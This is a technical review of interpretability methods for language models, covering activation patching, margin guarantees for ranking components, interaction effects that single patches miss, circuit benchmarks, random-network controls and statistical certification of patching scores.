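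For a distributed concept, the researcher can compare larger components, such as whole attention blocks, and apply the margin condition to their scores. This can reveal an effect that no single head shows, as it did for the position signal in layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The researcher must patch each block as a unit, because the sum of its heads' separate scores can miss or double-count their joint effect.

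## Does a score measured alone hold when another component changes?

A wide margin guarantees the order of the scores only for the kind of patch that produced them. In most maps, that patch changes one component at a time, but researchers often use the scores to predict what happens when several components change. Suppose patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that single patches generally cannot determine whether the head would still contribute 0.5 after an earlier head changes.

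### Two lines in a plane

Suppose component A feeds component B, and let the numbers $a$ and $b$ summarise their outputs. Each state of the pair is then a point in a plane. When an experimenter patches A, B recomputes its output. If the connection is affine (linear plus a constant), the resulting points lie on the line $b = ma + c$. Patching B leaves A at its original value $a_0$, so those points lie on the line $a = a_0$. Patching one component at a time therefore reaches only states on these two lines, whatever values the experimenter inserts.

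Now take any hypothesis about how the network's output depends on $a$ and $b$, and add a multiple of

$$g = (a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

The left factor is zero when the experimenter patches only B, and the right factor is zero when they patch only A, so the new hypothesis makes the same prediction as the old one for any patch to a single component.

For example, let the connection be $b = a$, with both outputs at 0 on the original prompt. On the counterfactual prompt, $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, because B also has other inputs that differ between the prompts. Two hypotheses about the output are

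$$Y_1 = 10 - a - 2b, \qquad Y_2 = 10 - a - 2b + 2a(b - a)$$

| Experiment | $a$ | $b$ | $Y_1$ | $Y_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Patch B | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Patch both | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Patch A, hold B at its original value | 1 | 0 | 9 | 7 |

Component B has a noising score of 4 under both hypotheses. Once A has changed, replacing B's original output with its counterfactual output still lowers the model's output by 4 under $Y_1$, from 9 to 5, but has no effect under $Y_2$. Changing the coefficient of $a(b-a)$ can give this effect any other value. If the next-highest component scored 0.5, B would have a margin of 3.5 with no measurement error, but that margin would still provide no information about B's effect after A changes.

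### How many hypotheses single patches cannot separate

Kadu and colleagues define an experiment's blind space as the differences between hypotheses that the experiment cannot detect. To measure its size, they consider all polynomials up to degree 3, which have 10 coefficients when there are two components. Along each line, such a polynomial becomes a cubic in a single variable, with four coefficients. The two lines cross at the original state and share its value, so together they determine $4 + 4 - 1 = 7$ dimensions. The other three, spanned by $g$, $ag$ and $bg$, make up the blind space.

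With $k$ components and affine connections, single patches determine $3k + 1$ dimensions, while the number of coefficients grows much faster:

| Components | Dimensions of the cubic class | Determined by single patches | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 71.4% |

Joint patching, which sets several components at once, can recover the whole class if the experimenter tries every combination of four values per component, or 1,024 combinations for five components. With two components, the experimenter can recover part of what is missing with fewer combinations by patching A while holding B at its original value. This adds a third line, which reduces the missing dimensions from three to one unless the connection is flat ($m = 0$).

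Single patches miss fewer terms with other types of connection. To be missed, a term must be zero along the whole curve that B follows when A changes. For the normalisation steps that Kadu and colleagues analyse, the simplest nonzero polynomial that is zero along this curve has degree 4. The factor $a - a_0$ raises the degree to 5, so single patches miss nothing in the cubic class. For softmax and gated connections, no nonzero polynomial is zero along the curve. These results assume idealised connections and a continuous range of patches. With finitely many patches, some nonzero polynomial of high degree is always zero at every tested point.

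### Weak evidence in trained networks

In a real network, B's recomputed outputs scatter around a line, so the term $g$ is small under single patches but not zero. Kadu and colleagues measured its size in 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, covering five tasks. Each run patched the outputs of two attention blocks and reduced each output to one number, its component along the direction that separates the two answer words. Each run used 448 single patches and 256 joint ones.

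They estimated $g$ from the internal states alone and compared its mean square under the two kinds of patch. In 171 of the 185 runs, the mean square was more than ten times as large under joint patching, which means the typical size of $g$ was more than three times as large. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the median ratio of mean squares was 244, or about 16 times in typical size. In 180 runs, the ratio for $g$ also exceeded the ratios for 95% of randomly chosen polynomials.

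No run had an exact blind space within the cubic class, so single patches could in principle have detected every difference. But modest noise or a slightly wrong model could hide the term. The counts come from a re-analysis of data the researchers had already inspected, and many runs share prompts. In 28 of the 38 groups of runs with the same prompt, every run exceeded the tenfold threshold.

The comparison also depends on the range of the patches. The single patches extended beyond the original and counterfactual values by half the distance between them. When the joint patches used only the counterfactual values, 105 runs seemed to contain some difference that joint patching detected less well than single patching. When both used the same range, only 9 runs did.

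### The four-point transport contrast

The table for $b = a$ suggests a direct test, which is to run the two experiments that single patching omits. Let $Y(a,b)$ be the output when the experimenter forces both components to chosen values, with $a_0$ and $b_0$ as the original ones. The transport contrast is

$$T = \big[Y(a,b) - Y(a,b_0)\big] - \big[Y(a_0,b) - Y(a_0,b_0)\big]$$

The left bracket is B's effect after A has changed, and the right bracket is B's effect measured alone. In the example, $T$ is 0 under $Y_1$ and 4 under $Y_2$. The formula has the same form as the interaction term for one component, except that only A changes instead of the rest of the network.

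The contrast $T$ also differs from the cross-interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure by patching two components together. Under $Y_1$, A and B have noising scores of 3 and 4 but a joint score of 5, so their cross-interaction is −2 even though $T$ is zero. Patching A alone also changes B's output, so the sum of the two scores counts part of that change twice. A non-zero cross-interaction can therefore come entirely from A's influence on B, while $T$ measures only how the network combines their outputs.

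Kadu and colleagues computed the contrast for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, with four S-inhibition heads as A and three name movers as B. They excluded runs whose output varied little, which left 31 runs on three prompts, each with 256 joint states. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by 2.62% of its typical size, as a root mean square over the joint states. The largest change within each run had a median across runs of 17.4% of the typical effect, and no change exceeded about 0.30 logits.

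They then preregistered two criteria and repeated the experiment on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates. In at least seven templates, the median contrast had to be below 0.10 logits and below 1% of the full range of the name mover's effect. It met both criteria in all eight. The absolute limit of 0.10 logits was easy to meet, because the median in the earlier runs had been 0.007. The relative limit was stricter, but 1% of the full range is still about 6.5% of the typical effect.

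The comparison with control heads failed because most of its contrasts were too close to the numerical noise of the computation. The researchers used four early heads with no known role in the task in place of the S-inhibition heads. Only 111 of the 268 resulting contrasts exceeded the noise tenfold, compared with all 281 for the S-inhibition heads. Under the registered rules, this failure makes the whole result exploratory.

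A more important limit is that the experiment sets the name mover's output directly. S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend, which changes what the name movers output. The contrast excludes this effect, so a small value does not mean that S-inhibition has little influence on the name movers.

### Why weak evidence and a small change are compatible

The 185 runs show how detectable the term $g$ would be if the network's output depended on it. The IOI experiment measures how far the output departs from the sum of two heads' effects. If an experiment can barely detect a term, its data cannot establish that the term is nearly absent, even if it is.

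Kadu and colleagues showed this by fitting a cubic model to the single patches from the IOI runs and using it to predict the contrasts. The median error was 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for predicting zero. The single patches constrained the interactions so poorly that the fitted model predicted large ones. Only the joint patches showed that the true values were small.

The contrast can be used to check the leading components of a map. If a change in A shifts the effects of two later components by at most $t$ each, and the original gap between those effects exceeds $2t$, then by the margin inequality the components keep their order. Checking all pairs among five components takes at most 20 extra runs for each prompt pair and set of patched values.

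A small contrast for one pair of heads does not extend to larger groups or to patches that let later heads recompute. When Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers and their backups together, the damage far exceeded the sum of the heads' separate effects. For a random set of the same size, the effects were approximately additive. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) reports a similar problem for pairs. In an analysis of ten IOI heads, three of them (9.9, 10.0 and 4.11) had almost no effect when ablated alone but contributed substantially in combination with others.

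### Several explanations for one behaviour

Different explanations can also agree on much richer tests than single patches. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Because the network was so small, they could test every subnetwork, and 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each allowed about 536 ways of reading its neurons as logic gates.

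They also worked in the other direction, starting from one algorithm that combines "A or B" with "not both" and another that combines "A but not B" with "B but not A". They found 159 ways to match the algorithms' intermediate values to neurons with an IIA of 100%, including matches for both algorithms. Widening the hidden layers from two to five neurons raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations.

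Language models can also contain several different subnetworks that perform the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for subnetworks that solve IOI while penalising overlap with those already found. Two subnetworks, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both reached 100% accuracy but shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of their union. A third had only three connections, running from the input through the first MLP layer and head 10.7 to the output, and reached 86.7%.

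Those three connections also show that testing connections separately can mislead. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation, but their test is lenient. It sets everything outside the subnetwork to zero and checks only whether the right name scores above the wrong one. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the right name's score in the intact network, so its success in the three-connection subnetwork may depend on a state that never occurs in the full network. In another experiment, repeated searches found much more similar subnetworks when each had to match the model's whole output distribution, and the smallest overlap between two IOI circuits rose from 6.4% to 34%.

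Different circuits can also implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models that were copying sequences of common or rare words. Connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others, even though the circuits looked specialised by word frequency. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

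Alternative sets of components can produce the same change even when the components hardly interact. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three small language models on two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to the answer "Scar". He patched 12 neurons with their activations from a question whose answer was the intermediate step, and tested all 4,096 subsets of these neurons. Patching all 12 changed the preferred answer to the intermediate step for 28 of 32 questions. For 17 of those 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each make this change alone.

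Yavuz found an interaction above his threshold in only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons. When neurons' effects roughly add and their total is far more than is needed to change the answer, separate subsets of those neurons can each change it. Consistent with this, he found such alternatives more often when the original logit difference was below 4 (13 of 15 questions) than when it was above 4 (4 of 13), though he chose that cutoff after seeing some of the data. When several subsets are each enough, a map that scores every neuron would show all the contributors, while a search for one minimal circuit would return an arbitrary selection of them.

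Whether it is a problem that several explanations fit depends on their purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that several may be acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour and helps to control it. For researchers who want a single answer, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends more targeted interventions, since asking fewer questions can never rule out an explanation that already fits. If several still fit, it recommends reporting all of them.

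## How are margin guarantees tested?

Experiments can test the error bound that a researcher puts into the margin inequality and show whether the condition holds often enough to be useful. The inequality itself is algebra, so no experiment can refute it.

### A design for the test

Testing a margin guarantee requires a network whose carriers the researcher already knows, either because someone built them in or because separate experiments established them. The researcher sets the error bound $e$, then checks whether each row's gap exceeds $2e$ before comparing the map with the known carriers, because a threshold chosen after the comparison can fit those rows but fail on new ones.

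Each row then falls into one of four groups. The counts here are invented, for a test with 200 rows:

| | Map right | Map wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition holds | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Condition fails | 112 | 48 | 160 |

In this example, the condition holds for 20% of the rows. The map is wrong in two (5%) of the rows where the condition holds and right in 112 (70%) of the rows where it doesn't. The two wrong rows are the most serious result because a true bound would allow none. Either some error exceeded $e$ or the list of carriers was wrong. The 112 correct rows without a guarantee show only that the condition is conservative.

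Testing a margin guarantee takes more than one rate. A condition that never holds has no errors, so its error rate has to be read alongside how often it holds. If the map were right in 95% of all rows, a condition that held at random would also appear 95% reliable. Here the map is right in 75% of all rows, so 95% reliability is a real improvement.

### Networks with built-in carriers

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns programs into transformers. The programs are written in RASP, a small language for describing what a transformer computes. Because the program specifies the mechanism, a researcher can check a map of the compiled network directly against it.

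These networks are too easy a test of a margin guarantee. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negligible interaction in 99 of 129 compiled programs. Even in the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

The variables in compiled networks do not overlap, so a perfect result with exact patching would mainly confirm that the code works. Gradient estimates could still be wrong on these networks, but success on them is weak evidence about trained models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that compiled benchmarks probably do not reflect the interactions in real transformers.

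Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built a more realistic set. They point out that most weights and activations in a compiled network are zero. They therefore trained 86 new transformers, 85 of them to follow the circuit of a Tracr program and one to follow a simplified IOI circuit. Each step of the circuit has an assigned component in the new network. Training penalises three kinds of error:

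- The network gives the wrong answer on an ordinary input.
- Patching an assigned component does not have the same effect as patching the matching step of the original circuit.
- Patching a component with no assigned role changes the answer.

The third penalty, the strictness loss, is their addition to an existing method. In the notation used here, for an original input $x$ with right answer $y_x$, another input $x'$, and a component $c$ with no assigned role, it is

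$$\sum_{x,\,x'} \text{Loss}\big(y_x,\; Y(x;\, c \leftarrow x')\big)$$

A network trained without the strictness loss can pass every patching test on the assigned components while other components also influence its output. Gupta and colleagues found such effects in networks trained this way. They trained their 16 main networks with the strictness loss until every patch on the validation inputs gave the required answer.

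The 86 networks are a better test than compiled ones, but still an easier test than an ordinary language model. The strictness loss pushes the effects of rival components towards zero, which widens the margins. Each network performs only one task, so Gupta and colleagues expect too few features for superposition, and testing these networks provides little evidence about overlap. In the IOI network, each step of the circuit corresponds to a whole layer, so the answer key does not show which head within a layer should score highest.

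A component with no assigned role may add a constant amount to the output. Zero ablation would remove this amount, so a map made that way could look wrong even if every measurement was accurate.

Gupta and colleagues used the 16 main networks to compare ways of finding circuits. A method that tests connections with real patches clearly beat one that learns which components to keep ($p \approx 0.0004$). Attribution patching with integrated gradients did almost as well as the real-patch method, while plain attribution patching did poorly. This gap is consistent with the errors that saturation causes, but the comparison covers whole circuits and doesn't measure how wide a margin has to be.

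### The robust collapse criterion

Khemais tested a sufficient condition on trained networks and reported how often it held. The condition concerns ablation, not a patching map. The networks are five small transformers, each with four layers of four heads, trained on the key lookup task described earlier. Each input lists three key-value pairs, then a marker and one more symbol. In format A, that symbol is the key to look up. In format B, it is a disguised key that the network must translate first. A matched pair has one input in each format, and both have the same correct answer.

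Let $s$ be the logit of the answer from reading the symbol literally minus the logit of the answer from translating it. The network is right when $s$ is positive in format A and negative in format B. An ablation collapses the pair if it leaves both scores with the same sign, so that the network treats both formats alike and gets exactly one of the two inputs wrong.

Write $\bar s$ for the average of the two original scores, $\bar q$ for the average amount by which the ablation lowers them, and $\Psi$ for the difference between the formats that remains afterwards. The new scores are

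$$s'_A = \bar s - \bar q + \tfrac12\Psi, \qquad s'_B = \bar s - \bar q - \tfrac12\Psi$$

Neither score can move further from $\bar s$ than $|\bar q| + \tfrac12|\Psi|$. The robust collapse criterion is therefore

$$|\bar s| > |\bar q| + \tfrac12|\Psi|$$

If it holds, both new scores have the same sign as $\bar s$.

For an invented pair with original scores of 5 and −3, $\bar s$ is 1. If $\bar q = 0.5$ and $\Psi = 0.4$, the right-hand side is 0.7, so the criterion certifies a collapse, and the new scores are indeed 0.7 and 0.3. If $\bar q = -2$ instead, the right-hand side is 2.2 and the criterion fails, but the pair still collapses, with new scores of 3.2 and 2.8. The criterion misses this case because it uses the absolute value of $\bar q$, which discards the direction of the shift, and here that direction was helpful.

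Khemais identified the carriers by patching all 20 heads and MLP layers in each network. A component counted as a carrier if patching it moved the score at least a quarter of the way from one format's value to the other's. Ablating every possible combination of carriers gave 39 ablations across the five networks. With 120 matched pairs for each, there were 4,680 cases:

| | Collapse | No collapse |
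|---|---|---|
| Criterion holds | 10.0% | 0% |
| Criterion fails | 34.5% | 55.5% |

Of all cases, 44.5% collapsed in the direction that the criterion predicts, more than four times as many as it certified. Khemais took $\bar q$ and $\Psi$ from the measured effects of each ablation, so every certified pair had to collapse by arithmetic. The empty cell for certified pairs that did not collapse is therefore not evidence about the networks. Testing whether the criterion predicts collapse would require bounding both quantities before the ablation.

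The criterion rarely holds because $\bar s$ is usually small, as it averages a positive and a negative number. The median size of $\bar s$ was 8.3% of the original difference between the two scores, compared with 14% for $\bar q$ and 21% for $\Psi$. In the median case, the right-hand side was 5.3 times too large for the criterion to hold.

The criterion still helped identify which ablations cause collapse. An average of 32% of pairs collapsed under ablations for which it certified fewer than 5% of pairs, compared with 88% under ablations for which it certified more than 25%. In the best case, an ablation of one head, it certified 71.7% of pairs and 96.7% collapsed. After this ablation, the network translated keys it should have read literally. Also ablating the MLP layer in the same block reversed the error, so the network read disguised keys literally, and the criterion certified only 0.8%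 of pairs.

### A threshold that did not last

Khemais also looked for a threshold on the interaction between components. The additive model described earlier predicts the result of an ablation by holding the surviving components' outputs fixed. The interaction is the largest difference, in logits, between this prediction and the ablated network's actual score. Khemais decided in advance that predictions were good if they matched the network's real answers on at least 90% of inputs and if the predicted rates of the two typical errors were within 10 percentage points of the actual rates.

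In the first 14 ablations, the additive model worked well where the interaction was below 6.78 logits and badly where it was above 9.95, and no ablations fell between these values. Khemais then kept this rule unchanged and applied it to all 39 ablations, 25 of them new, using fresh inputs. Nine broke the rule, including six of the new ones. Seven fell in the previously empty range, and three of the original 14 changed sides when Khemais measured them again.

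Larger interactions still generally went with worse predictions. The rank correlation was −0.83 over all 39 ablations and −0.85 over the 25 new ones. In a smaller network trained on a different lookup task, it was −0.90 over 15 ablations, although Khemais had to lower the threshold for counting carriers to get that many. Measuring interaction can therefore help a researcher decide which ablations to check first.

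### From ablation to a patching map

The collapse criterion tests whether two inputs get the same decision after an ablation, whereas a margin guarantee concerns which component has the largest effect. If two carriers have equal effects, removing both might collapse every pair, even though no experiment could rank one above the other. As described earlier, patching and ablation also measure different things. The 10% figure therefore does not estimate how often a margin condition would hold for a patching map.

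Khemais's second network gives an idea of what such a condition would require. The four largest normalised patching scores were 0.88, 0.35, 0.19 and 0.18, and no other component scored above 0.09. The margin inequality gives these limits on the error:

| Claim | Gap | Error bound must be below |
|---|---|---|
| The top component is truly first | 0.53 | 0.265 |
| The top two outrank all others | 0.16 | 0.08 |
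| The top four outrank all others | 0.09 | 0.045 |

The usual threshold of 0.25 gives two carriers, and the lower threshold of 0.15 gives four. The lower threshold requires much more accurate scores. Khemais gives no error bound for these scores, so the table shows only how accurate a researcher would have to show them to be.

### Benchmarks for trained models

In most trained models, nobody knows the true carriers, so researchers cannot check a map against them. They usually measure the map's faithfulness instead. They keep the part of the network that the map ranks highest, replace the activations everywhere else with counterfactual ones, and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

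Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, standardise this test in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It covers four tasks: IOI, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. For a circuit $C$ in a network $N$, faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component replaced. If the full network has a logit difference of 3.5, the fully replaced one has −3.5 and the circuit has 2.1, then $f = 5.6/7 = 0.8$.

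A ranking gives a circuit of any size, so Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and summarise the curve in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $k$ is the fraction of connections kept. CPR measures how well the circuits perform (higher is better), and CMD measures how far they depart from the full network (zero is best). A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers might have $f = 1.3$, which raises its CPR but counts as an error of 0.3 in its CMD.

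Neither measure checks the order at the top of a row, because swapping the two highest-ranked connections changes nothing at any size that includes both. Measuring faithfulness also requires patching many components together, and the decomposition that Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved shows that the result includes interactions among them. A map could therefore rank every individual effect correctly and still produce an unfaithful circuit.

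The benchmark also includes one network with a known IOI circuit. For that network, the score is the ROC-AUC for telling connections inside the circuit from those outside it. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report results for a public competition based on the benchmark, along with these scores for existing methods:

| Method | Known circuit, ROC-AUC | GPT-2 small on IOI, CMD |
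|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching, average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual activations | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Using average activations instead of counterfactual ones gave a slightly better ranking of the known circuit but a far less faithful circuit in GPT-2 small. Some of this difference may come from the test, which replaces activations with counterfactual ones and so matches the methods that do the same. The columns also describe different networks. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to treat high faithfulness as proof that a map has found the true carriers.

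One of the three teams in the circuit part of the competition recomputed the scores on random resamples of the data and removed connections whose sign kept changing. This resembles a margin condition, except that it compares each score with zero instead of with a competing score. Combined with two other changes to how connections are selected, it gave a CMD of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching.

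Another team combined several methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small, the highest for that task and model. Since the full network has $f = 1$, those circuits favoured the right name far more strongly than the network they were meant to explain. Arad and colleagues think no method is clearly best, because the ranking depends on the measure.

The second part of the competition was about finding the directions that carry a concept. Mueller and colleagues had found that DAS did best and that sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons. The competition's new methods used non-linear functions during training. In tests of Llama-3.1-8B on facts about cities, these methods raised the average IIA for a city's continent from 75% to 83–84%. Arad and colleagues call for further checks on this gain because of the problem with non-linear maps described earlier.

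### Why faithfulness cannot identify the carriers

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a very small network to show that faithfulness cannot always single out one circuit. Two components, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1 and pass it to an OR gate. Either one alone gives the right output on every input, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all perfectly faithful. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between {A} and {B}.

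Patching does separate the three circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B}. On input 0, setting A to 1 changes the network's output to 1. The circuit {B} leaves A out, so it wrongly predicts that the output stays at 0. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, which leaves {A, B}. In a map of denoising scores, both components would score 1, and the researcher would correctly list two carriers. This works because the example has only two pathways and the right patches are obvious. In a large network, finding the patches that separate the pathways is an open problem.

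### Components that lead every row

A map can be clean in every row and still give little information about any particular concept, because the definition compares components only within a row. A single MLP layer could therefore be the top component for every concept.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for this pattern in six tasks and five language models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of components by estimated importance. A task's circuit consisted of the components that appeared in at least half of the examples. They then measured two properties:

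- Consistency is the average share of an example's own circuit that belongs to the task circuit.
- The specificity gap is the loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit, minus the average loss from ablating the circuits of the other five tasks.

The tests used EAP-IG (the integrated gradients method described earlier) and relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a signal designed to preserve total attribution from layer to layer.

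| Parts of the circuit | Method | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers were consistent but hardly specific. For most tasks, ablating them did more damage than ablating random components of the same number and type, but they also matter for unrelated tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of these were MLP layers. Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. There were exceptions, such as IOI, where ablating the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged.

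These results suggest measuring the leading components' effects on an unrelated task as a simple control for any map. A wide margin in one row cannot replace this control, because it involves no comparison between rows.

Li and Subramani also found that the choice of method affected the circuits more than the choice of task. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

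Disagreement between two attribution methods can reveal a wrong error bound even when nobody knows which components carry the concept. Suppose two methods estimate the same patching effects, each with a claimed error of at most $e$, and each finds a gap above $2e$ between its top two components. If they rank different components first, at least one of the error bounds must be wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the bounds hold, since both methods could share the same error.

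### Random networks as a control

The "dead salmon" in the paper's title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses found regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. Interpretability methods can fail similarly by producing plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Sutter and colleagues reached perfect IIA in untrained language models, and Méloux and colleagues found several incompatible explanations even for small random networks.

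*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the whole method on randomised versions of the network. Let $T$ be any measure of how good the explanation looks, such as the margin in one row of a map. With $B$ random networks, the estimated p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks with } T \text{ at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If three of 100 random networks have a margin at least as wide as the trained network's, the p-value is $4/101$, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, but only if none has a margin that wide.

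The paper's own experiments use probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations, so they are only indirect evidence about patching. In one, probes read the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, an older language model. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 networks with random weights. In another, probes on Pythia-160M predicted the location of places from their names. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation, and the last layer of a network with random blocks still explained 38%. The trained model's later layers were clearly better than this control, but comparing them with guessing would have greatly exaggerated what they had learned.

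The choice of random network determines what the control can show. Randomising all the weights removes everything the network learned. Keeping the word vectors and randomising only the blocks, as in the Pythia experiment, isolates what the blocks add. In patching, a random network may give nearly the same output on both prompts, which makes normalised scores unreliable, so it is safer to compare margins in logits as well.

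A random network also has some component with the largest patching effect. If its margin exceeds $2e$, the inequality correctly identifies that component, even though the network has learned nothing. The control therefore tests how to interpret a row, not whether its order is correct. If random networks often produce margins as wide as the trained network's, the leading component may rank first because of the architecture rather than anything the network learned about the concept.

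## What can statistics and formal verification certify about a map?

Benchmarks and random controls test a map on a limited set of inputs. The average scores might differ on other prompts of the same kind, and statistics can bound that error. The result might also hold on average but fail on particular inputs. Ruling that out requires a proof that covers every input in some region.

### From a sample of prompts to a population

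An average patching score has a true value only relative to a population. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) asks researchers to declare both the population of inputs they want to draw conclusions about and the population of interventions, meaning what they patch and how. The reported number then estimates the average score over both populations. For patching, the score is the normalised denoising score, clipped to the range 0 to 1.

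Because this score is bounded, Hoeffding's inequality applies whatever the distribution of the scores. For $n$ independent prompt pairs, the measured average lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true average with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

Suppose the measured averages of two components differ by 0.1. By the margin inequality, their order is right if each average has an error below 0.05, and ensuring this requires $n \ge 200 \ln(2/\delta)$. Splitting a 5% chance of failure between the two components gives $\delta = 0.025$, so the researcher needs 877 prompt pairs. If the researcher picked the two components out of a map of 144 heads, all 144 bounds must hold at the same time, so $\delta$ falls to $0.05/144$ and the required number of pairs rises to 1,732.

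To be sure of certifying a true gap of 0.1, the errors must stay below 0.025, which takes four times as many prompt pairs.

The cut-off would also give a negative name mover and an irrelevant head the same score of 0. A head that raises the normalised score by 0.2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 0.2 on the rest has an average effect of zero but a clipped average of 0.1. A certificate for the clipped average therefore does not establish how heads rank by raw score.

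### Bounds that allow early stopping

The Hoeffding bound assumes that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. In practice, people look at the results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear. Each look is another chance to be misled by noise, so the 5% limit on the chance of error no longer holds.

A confidence sequence solves this problem by giving an interval after every prompt such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all of the intervals contain the true average. The simplest version divides the permitted chance of failure among all possible sample sizes, giving size $n$ the share $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$. These shares add up to $\delta$. For the gap of 0.1, the required numbers are:

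| Claim | Sample size fixed in advance | Free to stop at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Order of two components chosen beforehand | 877 | about 4,300 |
| Order of any two of 144 heads | 1,732 | about 5,300 |

Asiaee also uses a much less demanding construction based on betting. For each candidate value $m$ of the true average, an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by $1 + \lambda_t(R_t - m)$ after each score $R_t$. The stake $\lambda_t$ may depend only on earlier scores. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair and the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher can therefore rule out any $m$ for which the capital reaches 20. If every score were 0.97 and the stake were 0.5, the capital for $m = 0.90$ would grow by 3.5% per prompt and pass 20 after 88 prompts.

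On IOI in GPT-2 small, restoring circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the original behaviour on average. The number of prompts needed to certify a minimum recovery depended heavily on the method:

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Prompts for 0.90, betting | Prompts for 0.95, betting | Prompts for 0.90, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 | over 2,000 |
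| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 | over 2,000 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 | 1,875 |

The saving comes from the low variance of these scores, so it would be smaller for a component whose effect varies a lot between prompts. Asiaee tested the intervals in 500 runs per setting. Some runs were checked after every ten samples and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The betting intervals contained the true value in 93% to 100% of runs, always at or above the guaranteed rate.

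The framework also lets an experimenter sample suspected failures more often and reweight the scores so that the average still describes the declared population. In tests on an image classifier, this did not reduce the number of samples needed. With a sampler that learned from earlier failures, a typical run needed 118 samples to show that a poor approximation of the network fell below 70% agreement, compared with 88 for plain random sampling. Certifying a borderline case above 90% took 3,800 samples with the learned sampler and 1,217 with plain random sampling.

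### What the average leaves out

Changing the population of interventions can reverse the conclusion. Asiaee compared the image classifier, which reads handwritten digits, with simplified versions that kept some of the 512 units in one layer. Each test replaced the values of some kept units with their values on another image, in both networks, and checked whether the two networks gave the same answer. The best version with 256 units agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each kept unit had a 10% chance of replacement, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Reporting either figure without the replacement probability would be misleading.

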